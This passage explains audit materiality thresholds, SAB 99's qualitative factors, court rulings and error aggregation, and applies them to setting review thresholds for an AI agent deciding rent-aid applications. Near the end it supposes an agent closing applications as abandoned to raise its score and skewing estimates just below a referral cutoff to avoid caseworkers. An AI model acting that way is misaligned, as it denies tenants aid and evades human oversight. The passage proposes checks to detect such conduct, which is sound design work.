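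The best protection is to set the rules for changing the base before anyone knows which choice would be convenient. The PCAOB requires auditors to re-evaluate their materiality amounts when circumstances change enough that a reasonable investor would care about errors of a very different size. The IAASB requires them to record each amount and the factors they considered. Since 2012, British auditors have had to publish their thresholds, so a shareholder can see if one has doubled. The designer of an AI agent could easily do all of this, and the rent fund could put its threshold on the city's website.

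### What auditors choose in practice

*Materiality Guidance of the Major Public Accounting Firms* (Eilifsen and Messier, 2015) compared the internal guidance of eight of the largest US firms and found it very consistent, although the standards give auditors enough freedom to set very different thresholds. The firms used similar bases and percentages, set tolerable misstatement at similar shares of overall materiality, and agreed on what was clearly trivial. They differed in how they allowed for undetected errors when they evaluated the errors they had found.

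The firms' agreement on these percentages suggests that similar companies get similar audits, but it is weak evidence that the percentages are right. The firms may have copied one another, and all of them worked under the same regulators.

Guidance also doesn't show how auditors apply it. In *Auditors’ Quantitative Materiality Judgments*, Choudhary, Merkley and Schipper (2019) examined the actual materiality amounts, which US auditors rarely reveal. They used documents that eight large firms had given the PCAOB for inspections between 2005 and 2015, covering 2,150 companies and 4,284 client-years.

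The auditors' materiality amounts varied substantially around 5% of pretax income, and auditors used different bases, adjustments and percentages. But the size of a company's income, revenue and assets could explain about 90% of the variation in the dollar amounts. The weight of each measure depended on the company's circumstances, such as its financial performance.

Companies differ so much in size that size would explain most of the variation in thresholds even if auditors often disagreed, so the 90% figure doesn't show that judgment settles only 10% of the question. Suppose one auditor always used 4% of profit and another always used 6%. For a company earning $80 million, their thresholds would be $3.2 million and $4.8 million. That difference is tiny compared with the difference between companies, since the same auditors would set thresholds of $320 million and $480 million for a company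 earning $8 billion.

A less flattering report from the Australian Accounting Standards Board (AASB) cites academic research and anecdotes from audit partners as evidence that companies and auditors apply materiality largely mechanically. The two accounts are partly compatible, since an auditor can choose her base carefully and then apply the percentage mechanically.

To see whether the level of the threshold matters, Choudhary and colleagues also worked out a normal range for each company and called a threshold "looser" if it was near the top. Audits with looser thresholds tended to have fewer hours, lower fees and smaller proposed corrections to the accounts. In extreme cases, looser thresholds were also associated with more restatements, which are corrections to accounts already published.

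The restatements are the most telling result, because companies with extremely loose thresholds had more of them. Fewer hours and smaller corrections could mean that auditors reasonably did less work at companies with accurate books, but those companies should have had fewer restatements. The study can't prove that the loose thresholds caused the restatements, because a careless auditor might choose a high threshold and also do poor work within it. The sample is also unusual because the PCAOB tends to inspect risky audits, although the researchers' checks suggested that this had not distorted the results much.

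The clearest harm appeared at the extremes, which suggests that avoiding an extremely high threshold for an agent matters more than choosing between 4% and 5%.

### How percentages hide large events

All these thresholds rise with the company's size, so a very large company can lawfully leave out matters that would dominate a smaller company's filings. Georgiev calls these gaps "materiality blindspots".

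In 2011, Microsoft agreed to buy the internet telephone company Skype for $8.5 billion, its largest purchase up to that time. It announced the deal but did not file the agreement with the SEC, presumably because it considered it immaterial. The price was 7.8% of Microsoft's total assets, so even a 5% rule of thumb would have counted the agreement as material. Georgiev found that Microsoft bought 76 private companies in the ten years to August 2016 and filed none of the agreements, and that its filings did not give the price for 72 of them.

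Outsiders can't usually see what a company has left out of its reports, but they can check those of Berkshire Hathaway, a conglomerate, against those of its railway, BNSF, which files separately with the SEC because investors hold its debt. From 2011 to 2015, BNSF reported a lawsuit accusing it of fixing prices. At the end of 2015, it also estimated that injury claims would cost $330 million to $445 million and environmental claims $285 million to $500 million. Berkshire's reports for those years listed no individual lawsuits. One SEC rule let companies omit claims for less than 10% of their assets, a threshold Georgiev puts at $55.2 billion for Berkshire.

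One could reply that materiality should work this way. A loss of $445 million is about 0.08% of Berkshire's $552 billion in assets. If its shares lost value in the same proportion, an investor with $1,000 in Berkshire would lose about 80 cents, and she would be right not to read a page about it.

Georgiev has two answers. The first is that many people invest in the whole stock market, and the 100 largest companies made up about half of its value, so losses that are small for each company can add up in the same portfolio. The second is that large companies gain an unfair advantage. Microsoft could keep the terms of its Skype purchase private, while a smaller rival would have had to publish them. The first answer seems weaker, because an investor who owns the whole market needs to know her total losses, and it isn't obvious that more detail about each contract would help her much.

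He proposes keeping the materiality test and adding fixed dollar thresholds. For example, a company would have to file any agreement to buy another company for more than $1 billion, even if that was small relative to the buyer's assets. The SEC would have to choose the thresholds and update them for inflation. Georgiev (2026) repeats the warning about blind spots in *Disclosure as a Corporate Governance Tool*, while the SEC is reviewing its disclosure rules and proposing to relax many of them.

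The problem is more serious for an agent that makes decisions about people. Dividing by the size of the company makes some sense for investors because they share its losses, and each investor's part shrinks as the company grows. If the rent fund wrongly refuses a tenant, she bears the whole loss. If a state took over the fund and increased its budget from $40 million to $4 billion, a 1% threshold would rise from $400,000 to $40 million, but losing her home would be just as bad for her.

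### Three ways to choose a number for an agent

An agent's designer could base the initial escalation threshold on what the people the agent serves need to know, on how much its reviewers can read, or on the costs of errors and reviews.

Starting from people's needs is closest to what auditors do. The IAASB says that the main readers of a public body's accounts are often legislators and regulators, and that its total costs may be a suitable base. It also suggests learning the views of the people who govern the organisation. The rent fund committee's dozen invented cases could include errors costing $10,000, $100,000 and $1 million. The committee's answers would be more useful than a percentage borrowed from accounting, but they might produce far more referrals than anyone could handle, because people tend to say yes when asked whether they would like to know something.

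A designer who starts from reviewers' capacity avoids that problem. The rent fund's agent could rank its decisions by importance and refer the top 5.2%, which is as many as the caseworkers can review. This is practical and helps keep reviewers from tiring and approving everything. But the cutoff then depends on the number of staff. If the city dismissed half its caseworkers, the agent would refer only the top 2.6%, although errors in the decisions it no longer referred would do as much harm as before. A weekly limit has a similar flaw, because the agent might refer an application in a quiet week and decide an identical one alone in a busy week.

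The third approach compares costs. The agent should refer a decision if

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the agent is wrong, d is the chance that a reviewer would catch and correct the error, L is the loss if nobody does, and c is the cost of the review. The left side is the expected loss that the review avoids.

Suppose a review at the rent fund costs $30 and catches 80% of errors. The agent wants to approve a $1,000 grant and has a 2% chance of being wrong. The review would avoid an expected loss of 0.02 × 0.8 × $1,000 = $16, which is less than it costs. Now suppose the agent wants to refuse a family that will otherwise be evicted, and the city values the harm of a wrongful eviction at $10,000. With the same 2% chance of error, the review would avoid an expected loss of $160, so the agent should refer the case. It should refer any such refusal when the chance of error is above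 0.375%.

The rule can easily overstate the benefit of review, because reviewers also overturn decisions that were right. If caseworkers wrongly reject 1% of the correct $1,000 grants, and each rejection costs the household $1,000, these mistakes cost an average of about $10 per review. The benefit of reviewing the ordinary grant then falls from $16 to about $6.

*A Mathematical Framework for Legacy, Governance, and Decision Integrity in Enterprise AI* (Sarker, 2026) similarly defines the risk of a decision as its potential impact multiplied by one minus the system's confidence, so that a grave case counts as riskier than a trivial one even when the system is equally sure of both. Under a separate rule, the system may proceed only if the expected benefit of proceeding, minus the harm an error would do, exceeds the cost of review.

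That second rule can give the wrong answer because it ignores how much loss a review would prevent. Suppose proceeding has an expected benefit of $1,000, an error would cost $600, and a review costs $30. The difference between the benefit and the error cost is $400, so Sarker's rule lets the system proceed. But if the chance of error is 10% and a reviewer would catch 80% of errors, the review would prevent an expected loss of $48, which is more than its $30 cost. Sarker presents his framework as conceptual and has tested it only on simulated decisions.

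A threshold based on both costs and capacity works better than one based on either alone. The agent can rank decisions by the expected loss that a review would avoid, and refer as many of the top ones as the caseworkers can read. Suppose the last decision referred in a typical week has an expected avoidable loss of $90. Then a $30 review of a decision just below the cutoff would prevent almost $90 of expected harm, and the city should hire another caseworker. If the figure is $20, some reviews already cost more than the harm they are expected to prevent.

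But the formula needs accurate estimates, and the agent itself supplies the most important one, its chance of error. An agent that is wrong 5% of the time but reports a 1% chance of error will refer far too few cases to reviewers. Someone has to compare its estimates with what reviewers find, including in cases where it was confident.

The formula also does badly with questions of policy like the one about the sofa, where the agent may put the chance of error near zero. It's also hard to quantify the harm of taking a decision away from the committee. Sarker's partial solution is to make the system escalate when its sources lack the authority to settle a question, however confident it is. The agent would then have to refer the case of the woman on the sofa, if it noticed the gap in the fund's rules.

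### The rent fund's numbers

The fund spends $40 million a year and makes no profit, so its total spending is the natural base. At 1%, as in the IAASB's example for a not-for-profit, its overall materiality is $400,000. The working level is 75% of overall materiality, or $300,000, and the trivial amount is 5% of it, or $20,000.

These amounts suit problems that affect many applications. At an average of $1,000 per grant, $400,000 is 400 grants. If the agent misread wages in that many cases, the error would matter to the fund as a whole, and the committee would want to hear about it. At the working level, checks on the agent should be good enough to catch a problem affecting about 300 grants. Below $20,000, or 20 grants, staff can correct a mistake without adding it to the list of errors. The committee should still test the 1% against its own views. If most of its members would want to know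 about a $100,000 mistake, the percentage is too high.

The amounts are too large for decisions about individual households. The average grant is $1,000, so an agent that ignored everything below the trivial amount of $20,000 would ignore almost every application it decided. The base makes this worse, because a refusal costs the fund nothing. If the agent wrongly refused 400 families, spending would be $400,000 lower and the accounts would look healthier.

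Auditors would face the same limit. The IAASB tells them to consider the needs of the readers of accounts as a group, not the effects on particular individuals, whose needs may vary widely. That is reasonable for published accounts, but a household facing eviction is such an individual. If the landlord will go to court unless he receives $1,000 by Friday, a grant that is $100 too small may not help at all.

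So the fund needs a separate, lower level for these households, perhaps $100, as an auditor sets a lower one for dealings with the chief executive's brother. Before the agent refuses such a household or pays it less than it asked for, a caseworker should see the decision if a mistake could leave the household $100 or more short. The designer can specify these cases in advance because the application form can ask whether the landlord has started eviction proceedings.

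The caseworkers could probably manage this. If 1,500 such decisions came up in a year, they would take about 29 of the 50 weekly reviews and leave 21 for everything else. If 3,000 came up, they would exceed the caseworkers' capacity, and the city would have to hire more people or rank the cases by expected loss.

The level for evictions should be a fixed sum, as Georgiev recommends for large companies, not a share of the budget. If the city doubled the fund to $80 million, the overall level would rise to $800,000, but a $100 debt would matter just as much to a landlord.

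## Judging small matters by their nature

The rent fund's overall materiality of $400,000 already has one exception, the $100 level for households facing eviction. It will need others, because any dollar threshold misses some small errors that are important. The SEC's staff listed nine signs of such errors in Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99 (SAB 99), after learning that some companies treated the usual 5% threshold as an allowance for error.

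### Why the SEC's staff wrote the bulletin

In September 1998, SEC chairman Arthur Levitt gave a speech about earnings management, the practice of adjusting accounts to show the profits managers want. Stock market analysts publish forecasts of each company's profits, and investors punish companies that fall short. The speech, *The "Numbers Game"* (Levitt, 1998), described a large company that missed its forecast by one penny a share and lost more than 6% of its market value in a day. Managers therefore have a strong reason to adjust the accounts even when the shortfall is only a penny a share.

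According to Arthur Levitt, then chairman of the SEC, some managers exploited the materiality threshold by deliberately recording errors below a set percentage. If anyone asked, they replied that the effect was too small to matter. Levitt wondered why, in that case, they worked so hard to create the errors. He knew of one Fortune 500 company that was told by its auditors about a significant error and justified it as falling below a ceiling of 6% of earnings. He asked the SEC's staff for guidance, and they published SAB 99 in August 1999.

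The managers had some support from judges. FindLaw's *SEC Release On Materiality In Financial Disclosure* reports that courts had used cut-offs between 1% and 10% to find errors immaterial. In *Parnes v. Gateway 2000*, for example, shareholders alleged that a computer company had overstated its assets by $6.8 million, or 2%. The appeals court held that this would not have put off a reasonable investor buying into a risky, fast-growing company.

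### An error of 4%

The SEC's staff began with the example of a hypothetical company that had overstated its net income by 4%, or two cents a share. Because no item in its accounts was wrong by more than 5%, the managers and the auditor concluded that the errors were immaterial.

The staff replied that the managers and the auditor may not assume this. They can use a 5% rule for a preliminary assumption that a smaller error is unlikely to matter, but they must then consider everything else that is relevant, because relying on a percentage alone "has no basis in the accounting literature or the law".

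If two cents is 4%, the company earned about 50 cents a share but reported 52. Suppose it had earned 40 cents the year before and analysts expected 45. Investors would have correctly concluded that the company did much better than last year and beat the forecast. But if analysts expected 51 cents, the same error made a missed forecast look like a beaten one. And if the company had earned 51 cents the year before, the error made a fall in profits look like a rise. The error is 4% each time, so you can't tell from the percentage whether it is harmless or misleading.

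A company's share price can help show whether a small error is material. If the shares have moved sharply after small surprises in the past, investors evidently care about small amounts. The staff thought that market reaction was too blunt a test to use alone, but managers who expect an error to move the price must take that into account. An error may still be material if they expect no reaction.

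### The nine factors

The staff's nine factors fall into six groups based on why each one matters, though the staff did not arrange them that way. The manufacturer from the last section, with its overall materiality of $4 million, can illustrate most of them.

Three of the factors concern errors that change a conclusion by turning a loss into a profit, hiding a missed forecast, or disguising a change in a trend. Suppose the manufacturer loses $1 million one year, but a $3 million error lets it report a $2 million profit. If the auditor has switched her base to revenue, her threshold is still $4 million, so the error falls below it.

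Two factors concern obligations, one to regulators and the other to lenders and other contract partners. Suppose the manufacturer's bank can demand repayment if current assets, such as cash and inventory, fall below twice the bills due within a year. The accounts show current assets of $200 million and bills of $100 million. If the company has overstated its inventory by $1 million, it has broken the agreement and may lose its financing over an error of half a percent.

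Another factor is whether the error increases the managers' pay. If the chief executive gets a $1 million bonus for reaching a profit of $80 million, and the true figure is $79.9 million, a $100,000 error costs the shareholders $1 million. It also gives them reason to doubt the other figures she has approved. Read literally, this factor would cover too many errors, because many executives earn slightly more with every extra dollar of profit. It works best for errors that put a manager past a bonus target, which is the example the staff gave.

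An error may also conceal an unlawful transaction. A $50,000 bribe recorded as a consulting fee barely affects profit, but investors would want to know that the company pays bribes, and the false label prevents them from finding out.

The next factor is which part of the business the error affects. If managers keep telling investors that a small battery division is the company's future, an error in that division's sales matters more than an error of the same size in the sales of the old factories.

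Finally, the staff asked whether the company could have measured the item precisely. A company can add up its unpaid bills to the dollar, so a $500,000 discrepancy there means somebody made a mistake or lied. An honest estimate of what a pending lawsuit will cost might be anything from $5 million to $20 million, so a $500,000 difference means very little.

The list in SAB 99 doesn't weight its factors, so two auditors can agree that an error hides a missed forecast and disagree about whether missing it by a penny is important. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes US accounting rules, had refused to publish general numerical standards because it thought none could capture everything that goes into an experienced person's judgment. SAB 99 still relies on that judgment, but its list makes the relevant facts harder to overlook.

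### Why intent is evidence

The staff called intent possible evidence that an error is material. They did not claim that intent itself makes an error material, and it does not make the error any larger. A manager who takes the trouble to move two cents of profit into this year presumably believes that investors will notice two cents, and she usually knows her investors well. In *Basic*, the Supreme Court treated trading by insiders as a clue to materiality for much the same reason.

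She may be wrong. A nervous manager might falsify a figure that nobody reads, so the inference is stronger for the profit figure that analysts follow than for a line in the notes to the accounts.

The staff had another argument, which doesn't depend on whether the manager is right about any one error. If executives may move profit by up to 5% whenever they like, every profit figure they publish is uncertain by that much. Suppose the manufacturer earns $80 million two years in a row but reports $76 million the first year and $84 million the second. Both figures are within 5% of the truth, but investors see profit grow by 10.5% when actual profit was flat.

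The argument does not cover small errors that systems produce in the normal course of business. Investors learn nothing about the executives' honesty from a payroll program that rounds the wrong way.

A deliberate error can be illegal even if it is immaterial. A separate law requires public companies to keep books that are accurate in "reasonable detail", which means enough detail to satisfy prudent officials in running their own affairs. To judge whether an uncorrected error breaks this law, the SEC staff suggested also considering how significant it is, how it arose, what it would cost to correct, and how clear the accounting rules are. A former SEC chairman said that companies shouldn't normally spend thousands of dollars to save hundreds. So a company needn't pay an accountant $5,000 to trace a $300 discrepancy, but it would find it hard to defend leaving a known error in the books if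 someone could fix it in a minute.

An auditor who finds a deliberate misstatement may also have to plan more tests, and even consider resigning, because she relied on the managers' explanations of many other figures and now has less reason to believe them.

### Courts and amounts under 5%

SAB 99 does not bind judges, but the year after it appeared, a federal appeals court in New York relied on it in a shareholder suit against Citizens Utilities. The company had boasted of more than fifty consecutive years of rising revenue and earnings. Its shareholders alleged that it had earned $10.1 million in fees in 1995 for helping to finance a Hungarian telephone business, but had held them back and reported them as 1996 income. Citizens could meet its 1995 projections without the fees, and reporting them that year would have made it harder to show growth in 1996.

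The disputed fees, including those from later in 1996, came to about $22 million, or 1.7% of the year's revenue. The trial judge quoted a newspaper article reporting that most auditors set the materiality threshold between 3% and 10%, and dismissed the case.

The Second Circuit revived the case in *Ganino v. Citizens Utilities Company* (2000). The first-quarter figures show why 1.7% was misleading. Citizens reported income of $38.9 million for the quarter, up 15%, or about $5 million, from the year before. As much as $6.9 million of that income, nearly 18%, allegedly came from the fees, which may have accounted for all of the growth. The court called SAB 99 persuasive and considered two of its factors especially relevant, the disguised trend and the missed forecast. According to the law firm Akin Gump, courts have overwhelmingly endorsed SAB 99's approach.

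The Second Circuit went further in *Landmen Partners, Inc. v. The Blackstone Group, L.P.* (2011), usually called *Litwin v. Blackstone*. Blackstone, an investment firm, first sold shares to the public in June 2007. Buyers later complained that it had failed to warn them of trouble at two companies its funds had invested in. One was FGIC, whose subsidiary insured bonds and had taken on billions of dollars of risk from shaky mortgages. Blackstone's stake was worth $331 million, or 0.4% of the $88.4 billion it managed. The other was Freescale, a chip maker that had just lost an exclusive agreement with its largest customer. The $3.1 billion invested in Freescale was 3.5% of the money Blackstone managed.

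The trial judge had dismissed this case too. According to Mondaq (2011), nobody disputed that both investments were below 5%, but the private equity business that held them was so important to Blackstone that investors would want to know about anything likely to damage its future revenue. That business managed 37% of the firm's assets, and Blackstone had told investors that its success in private equity helped its other businesses. Blackstone's later cut to its valuation of FGIC accounted for 69% of the fall in the private equity business's revenue for the year.

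Blackstone objected that the court had looked at one business and ignored its relation to the whole firm, but the Supreme Court declined to hear the case (SCOTUSblog, *Blackstone Group, L.P. v. Litwin*). The objection has some force, because a smaller base makes any percentage larger. Measured against the private equity business alone, Freescale's share rises from 3.5% to 9.4%. But FGIC's is still only about 1%, so the smaller base can't explain the whole decision. The court relied on the role of the business as well as its size.

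Both rulings came early in the lawsuits, when judges assume that the shareholders' allegations are true. At that stage, judges dismiss a case for immateriality only if the matter is so obviously unimportant that reasonable people couldn't disagree. The decisions therefore established only that a percentage below 5% was not enough to end the case, not that the omission was material.

Companies still win some of these cases. In *Hutchison v. Deutsche Bank Securities*, the same appeals court held that a company's failure to disclose problems with loans worth less than 5% of its assets was immaterial. The Harvard Law Review's comment, *Hutchison v. Deutsche Bank Securities Inc* (2012), criticizes the court for measuring the loans against assets, since shareholders would probably care more about the company's equity or income. Equity is what remains after the company pays its debts. If a company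 has $100 million in assets and $90 million in debts, a loss of 4% of its assets wipes out 40% of its equity. Paul Weiss' *Second Circuit Affirms Dismissal of Securities Fraud Suit on Materiality Grounds* (2015) describes a later win for the Royal Bank of Scotland, in which the court considered both the numbers and SAB 99's other factors and upheld the dismissal of the case before trial.

| Case | Size by one measure | Size by another | Result |
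|---|---|---|---|
| *Parnes* | 2% of assets | | Immaterial |
| *Ganino* | 1.7% of a year's revenue | Up to 18% of a quarter's income | Case continues |
| *Litwin*, FGIC | 0.4% of assets managed | About 1% of the private equity business | Case continues |
| *Litwin*, Freescale | 3.5% of assets managed | 9.4% of the private equity business | Case continues |
| *Hutchison* | Under 5% of assets | | Immaterial |

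### Whether companies and auditors use the factors

Auditors propose corrections called adjustments, which managers can decline, or "waive." An auditor who accepts a waiver has judged the error immaterial, so waived adjustments are a good place to look for cases where auditors neglected the qualitative factors.

Choudhary, Merkley and Schipper, in *The Costs of Waiving Audit Adjustments*, examined a large sample of audits that the PCAOB had inspected. What appears to be an earlier version of the study, described in IMA's *Mistakes Happen*, covered 1,681 companies inspected between 2005 and 2014. The researchers found that waived adjustments were linked to material misstatements in the accounts and to incentives to meet or beat earnings targets. The following year, auditors of companies that had waived adjustments worked more, charged more and proposed larger or more numerous adjustments.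 The University of Arizona's *Audit Research by Eller Accounting Professor Cited by Forbes* (2020) adds that these companies faced a greater risk of having to restate their accounts.

The link with earnings targets is discouraging. A missed forecast is one of SAB 99's nine factors, so a company close to its target should correct more of its small errors. But managers at these companies also have the most to gain by waiving them. The study can't show that waiving caused the later trouble, since a company with poor bookkeeping would probably waive more adjustments and make more serious errors. But the extra work the following year suggests that auditors saw the waivers as a warning.

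*The Impact of Changes in the Reporting Environment* examines 458 adjustments that one of the four largest audit firms proposed in 163 audits during 2002, soon after several financial scandals. Managers waived 24.2% of them, or about 111. The paper describes a dramatic reduction in waivers at a time when investors and a new regulator were watching closely. If that scrutiny caused the drop, the share waived in a quieter year could be considerably higher.

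The evidence on accounting estimates is more encouraging. Companies have to estimate things like how long their machines will last, and they must disclose any change to an estimate that has a material effect. Paik, Chung and colleagues collected 4,335 such disclosures by 2,050 companies from 2006 to 2016 for *Materiality Thresholds* (2021). About 60% were below the usual numerical thresholds. They concluded that companies were using lower thresholds, considering qualitative factors, or both.

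The researchers could not see the companies' reasons, so they inferred from the small amounts that the companies had used qualitative factors. They also had no record of changes that companies decided not to disclose. If a hundred companies made small changes and ten disclosed them, the sample would include only those ten. So the 60% shows that companies often disclose small changes, but not that they disclose most of the small changes that matter. The researchers also found considerable variation among auditors and industries, as one would expect from a list of factors without weights.

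Paik and colleagues also cite a study of companies that restated their accounts to correct errors in how they accounted for leases. The restatements clustered around 5% of earnings, so that percentage still seems to have guided many of the decisions, although about a third of the restatements were smaller.

### Does the bulletin work in only one direction?

Critics complain that companies can use SAB 99 to judge a small error material but not to judge a large one immaterial. The bulletin covers at length why a 1% error may matter if it hides a missed forecast, but has no guidance on a 10% error that nobody would care about. A cautious company will therefore correct anything doubtful. In 2007 about 1,000 of some 12,000 US reporting companies restated their accounts, and with that many corrections investors may struggle to tell which are serious. SAB 99 was only one possible cause of the restatements,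 since accounting rules had also become more complicated.

Suppose the manufacturer records $6 million of storage costs as transport costs. The error is above its $4 million threshold, but total costs and profit are correct, and few investors would change their view of the company.

One reply is that the law already covers this case. The reasonable investor test applies to large errors as well as small ones, and so does the accounting board's statement that size alone is not generally enough to judge materiality. The staff wrote about small errors because companies were abusing them.

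There is also a practical reason to treat the two differently. The person who argues that a large error is unimportant is often the person who made it. An unnecessary correction wastes a little of investors' time, whereas a bad excuse can leave them with false accounts. This reasoning seems right for any single error, but it doesn't answer the critics' point about a thousand corrections.

The rent fund's agent should also use qualitative factors only to refer more matters, never fewer, because people could too easily misplace their trust in an agent that excused its own large errors. If the agent pays a landlord $25,000 twice and the bank returns the second payment the same day, the error still goes on the list because it is above the fund's trivial amount. The manager, rather than the agent, can then decide that errors the bank reverses within a day no longer need to be listed.

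### Factors for the rent fund

Each group of factors has a counterpart at the fund:

- **A changed conclusion.** Suppose the income limit is $3,000 a month. If the agent overstates an income of $2,990 by $20, the applicant loses her whole grant. The same error in an income of $1,500 changes nothing.
- **A broken obligation.** The state might contribute money on condition that the fund answers every applicant within 30 days. One late answer costs the fund nothing by itself, but it may put the state's contribution at risk.
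- **A benefit to whoever decides.** The city might score the agent on how many applications it closes within ten days. On the tenth day, one applicant's landlord still hasn't confirmed her rent. If the agent marks the application as abandoned, its score improves and she gets nothing.
- **Concealment.** The agent might replace an earlier note in a file with a corrected one, leaving no trace of the mistake. A caseworker should see the change even if the payment was right.
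- **An important part of the programme.** If the city has promised to help people leaving shelters, an error affecting ten of them matters more than its cost of perhaps $10,000 suggests.
- **Precision.** The rent on a signed lease is exact, so a $50 error in it suggests that the agent is misreading leases. A $50 error in a forecast of a courier's earnings is normal.

The third factor can apply to software even though software has no salary. If developers trained the agent to raise a score, or the city keeps whichever version scores best, the effect can be similar to paying a manager a bonus. The designer shouldn't rely on the agent to notice this. A separate program can find applications that the agent closed as abandoned on the ninth or tenth day and hold them for a caseworker.

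Intent is harder to translate, because it's unclear what an agent intends and its explanation of a decision may be inaccurate. The designer can instead look for the pattern that worried Levitt. Suppose the agent must refer a case when its possible mistake would leave a household short by $100 or more, and it estimates shortfalls of $90 to $99 in 300 cases but $100 to $109 in only 20. A natural spread of amounts would rarely drop so suddenly at the referral threshold. The designer can conclude that something is wrong with the estimates without deciding whether the agent meant to avoid caseworkers.

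These factors can easily use up the caseworkers' time. After the eviction cases, they have room for about 21 reviews a week. If 5% of the 50,000 applicants have incomes close to the limit, referring all of them would add 48 a week. But most of those incomes will be clear from a payslip, so checking them again would achieve little. If a fifth of these near-limit applications also have conflicting or missing documents, and the agent refers only those, it adds about 10 reviews a week and leaves room for 11 based on the other factors.

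### What AI developers leave to the model's judgment

AI developers give their models similar lists of considerations. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, generally favors good judgment over strict rules but keeps a few absolute prohibitions. It says that waiting for a person can waste a lot of time on a long task, so it encourages Claude to keep working where possible, for example by asking a question and meanwhile making choices that people can easily see and undo. But it calls for special caution before a destructive action, when a pause is most likely to be worth the delay.

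OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document about how its models should behave, takes a similar approach in its 2025 versions. The model should weigh the downsides of a wrong assumption against those of asking the user. When it works by itself, it should stay within the agreed scope and limit side effects that people haven't approved.

This guidance suits a general-purpose model, since no single sum would work as a threshold for both booking hotels and deleting files. But the rent fund's agent could follow it carefully and still not escalate the case of the woman on the sofa. Refusing her deletes nothing, the city can reverse the refusal later, and deciding applications is within the agent's agreed scope. The designer has to add that the committee decides any new interpretation of the fund's rules.

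There is some evidence that models apply open standards inconsistently. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Sleight and colleagues wrote requests that forced a choice between two legitimate values, such as fairness to customers and a company's profits. They tested twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and found more than 70,000 requests on which the models' answers differed substantially. Three models then judged whether answers complied with OpenAI's model spec, and their judgments agreed only moderately.

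The researchers looked for difficult requests, so their total doesn't show how often models disagree in ordinary work. They also studied what models answer, not when an agent stops to ask. Models from different companies may also disagree with each other even if each is consistent with itself.

The rent fund needs to know how consistent its agent is, and it could easily test this. The designer could run each of the committee's dozen invented cases fifty times, changing only details that shouldn't matter, such as the applicant's name and the order of her documents. If the agent refers the woman on the sofa in 48 of the 50 runs, it is probably applying the standard as intended. If it refers her in only 30, her chance of reaching the committee depends on details such as the order of her documents, and the designer should replace that part of the standard with a rule.

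## Adding up matters that are small one by one

An agent that applies the rent fund's rules consistently will also repeat its mistakes. If it misreads one word and sets a grant $60 too low, no caseworker would think that grant worth reporting, but the same error in 10,000 cases costs tenants $600,000. Auditors have a similar problem: a company's errors may each be too small to matter and still add up to a false set of accounts. They deal with it by listing the errors they find, estimating the ones they haven't found, and judging the total.

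### The auditor's list

The auditor's list under the PCAOB's AS 2810 leaves out only clearly trivial errors, so at the manufacturer it includes anything of $200,000 or more and smaller errors that matter for other reasons. If she isn't sure whether an error is trivial, she must treat it as not trivial. An unnecessary entry only makes the list one line longer, but an error she leaves off will be missing from every total she calculates later.

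She then has to estimate the errors she hasn't seen, because she has usually checked only a sample. The PCAOB's sampling standard, *AS 2315*, gives the example of an auditor who checks 50 items out of 1,000 and finds $3,000 of overstatements. She has checked a twentieth of the items, so she multiplies by 20 and estimates the total overstatement at $60,000.

A different 50 items might have contained more or fewer errors, so she also needs a margin for chance variation. If the tolerable misstatement for an account is $50,000, she can be fairly confident that the true error is below that limit when her estimate is $10,000, but not when it is $45,000.

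The same reasoning applies to the whole list. Suppose the manufacturer's uncorrected errors total $3.5 million and overall materiality is $4 million. The total is below the threshold, but $600,000 of undetected errors would take it over. The auditor must either do more work or get the managers to correct enough errors to reduce that risk. If they correct $2 million, she has $2.5 million of room for undetected errors instead of $500,000.

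AS 2810 also forbids her to assume that an error is isolated. When she finds a January sale in December's revenue, she has to ask how it got there. A clerk who misread one date may have misread others, and a program that uses the wrong date will have misdated every sale it processed. Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), publishes its own edition of the international standard on this subject. *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 450* (2025) lists a breakdown in the company's controls and a mistaken assumption that the company has applied widely as signs that there may be other errors. An AI agent can make the same kind of mistaken assumption when it misreads a rule and applies that reading widely.

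Managers can choose not to correct an error on the list, but the auditor can only judge the combined effect of the uncorrected errors if she has written them down.

### Errors that cancel out

Netting means offsetting errors that have opposite effects. Suppose the manufacturer's accounts overstate both its revenue and its expenses by $30 million. The net error in its profit is zero. But if revenue was really $970 million, down from $980 million the year before, the accounts show revenue rising to $1 billion when it actually fell.

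In SAB 99, the SEC's staff said that an equal overstatement of expenses does not cure a material overstatement of revenue. Companies and auditors must judge each misstatement by itself before adding them all up and looking at the effect on each subtotal and total. If they netted the errors first, they could miss errors that offset each other.

The FRC allows netting of errors within the same account, once the auditor has considered whether other errors remain undetected. If one count of the manufacturer's inventory is $300,000 too high and another is $300,000 too low, the total is right. But two bad counts in one warehouse suggest that the staff count badly, and their next errors may not cancel out.

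The SEC's staff also urged care in offsetting an error in an exact figure against an error in an estimate. Suppose a company has left out $2 million of unpaid bills, and its managers reply that they set aside $2 million too much for a lawsuit. An auditor can check the bills, but nobody knows yet what the lawsuit will cost. If the original estimate for the lawsuit was right, profit is overstated by $2 million.

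Managers can also make errors cancel out, or keep them from cancelling out, when it suits them. If the auditor finds one error that overstates profit by $3 million and another that understates it by $3 million, managers may correct only the second, which leaves profit overstated by $3 million. They may also report another error that offsets one the auditor found. The PCAOB treats both as possible signs of bias, and in the second case the auditor has to find out why nobody noticed the error earlier.

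### Reasonable estimates that all lean the same way

Under AS 2810, an estimate outside the range of reasonable figures counts as a misstatement, measured by the difference between the estimate and the nearest reasonable figure. An estimate inside the range ordinarily doesn't count as a misstatement, even if the evidence best supports a different number. Managers can therefore choose the most convenient end of every range without adding anything to the auditor's list of misstatements.

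Suppose the manufacturer has to estimate three costs:

| Cost | Reasonable range | Best estimate | Amount recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs under warranty | $10–14 million | $12 million | $10 million |
| Customers who won't pay | $5–8 million | $6.5 million | $5 million |
| A lawsuit | $3–6 million | $4.5 million | $3 million |
| Total | | $23 million | $18 million |

Each recorded amount is defensible, but together they make profit $5 million higher than the best estimates would, which is more than the $4 million threshold. AS 2810 therefore has a separate test for differences that all push profit the same way. The auditor must consider whether the managers are biased, and whether the bias and the uncorrected errors together make the accounts materially wrong.

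She must also compare the estimates with last year's. If managers chose the top of each range in a good year and the bottom in a bad one, they moved profit from the good year to the bad one. With the costs in the table, they would have recorded $28 million in the good year and $18 million in the bad one, although the best estimate was $23 million in both years.

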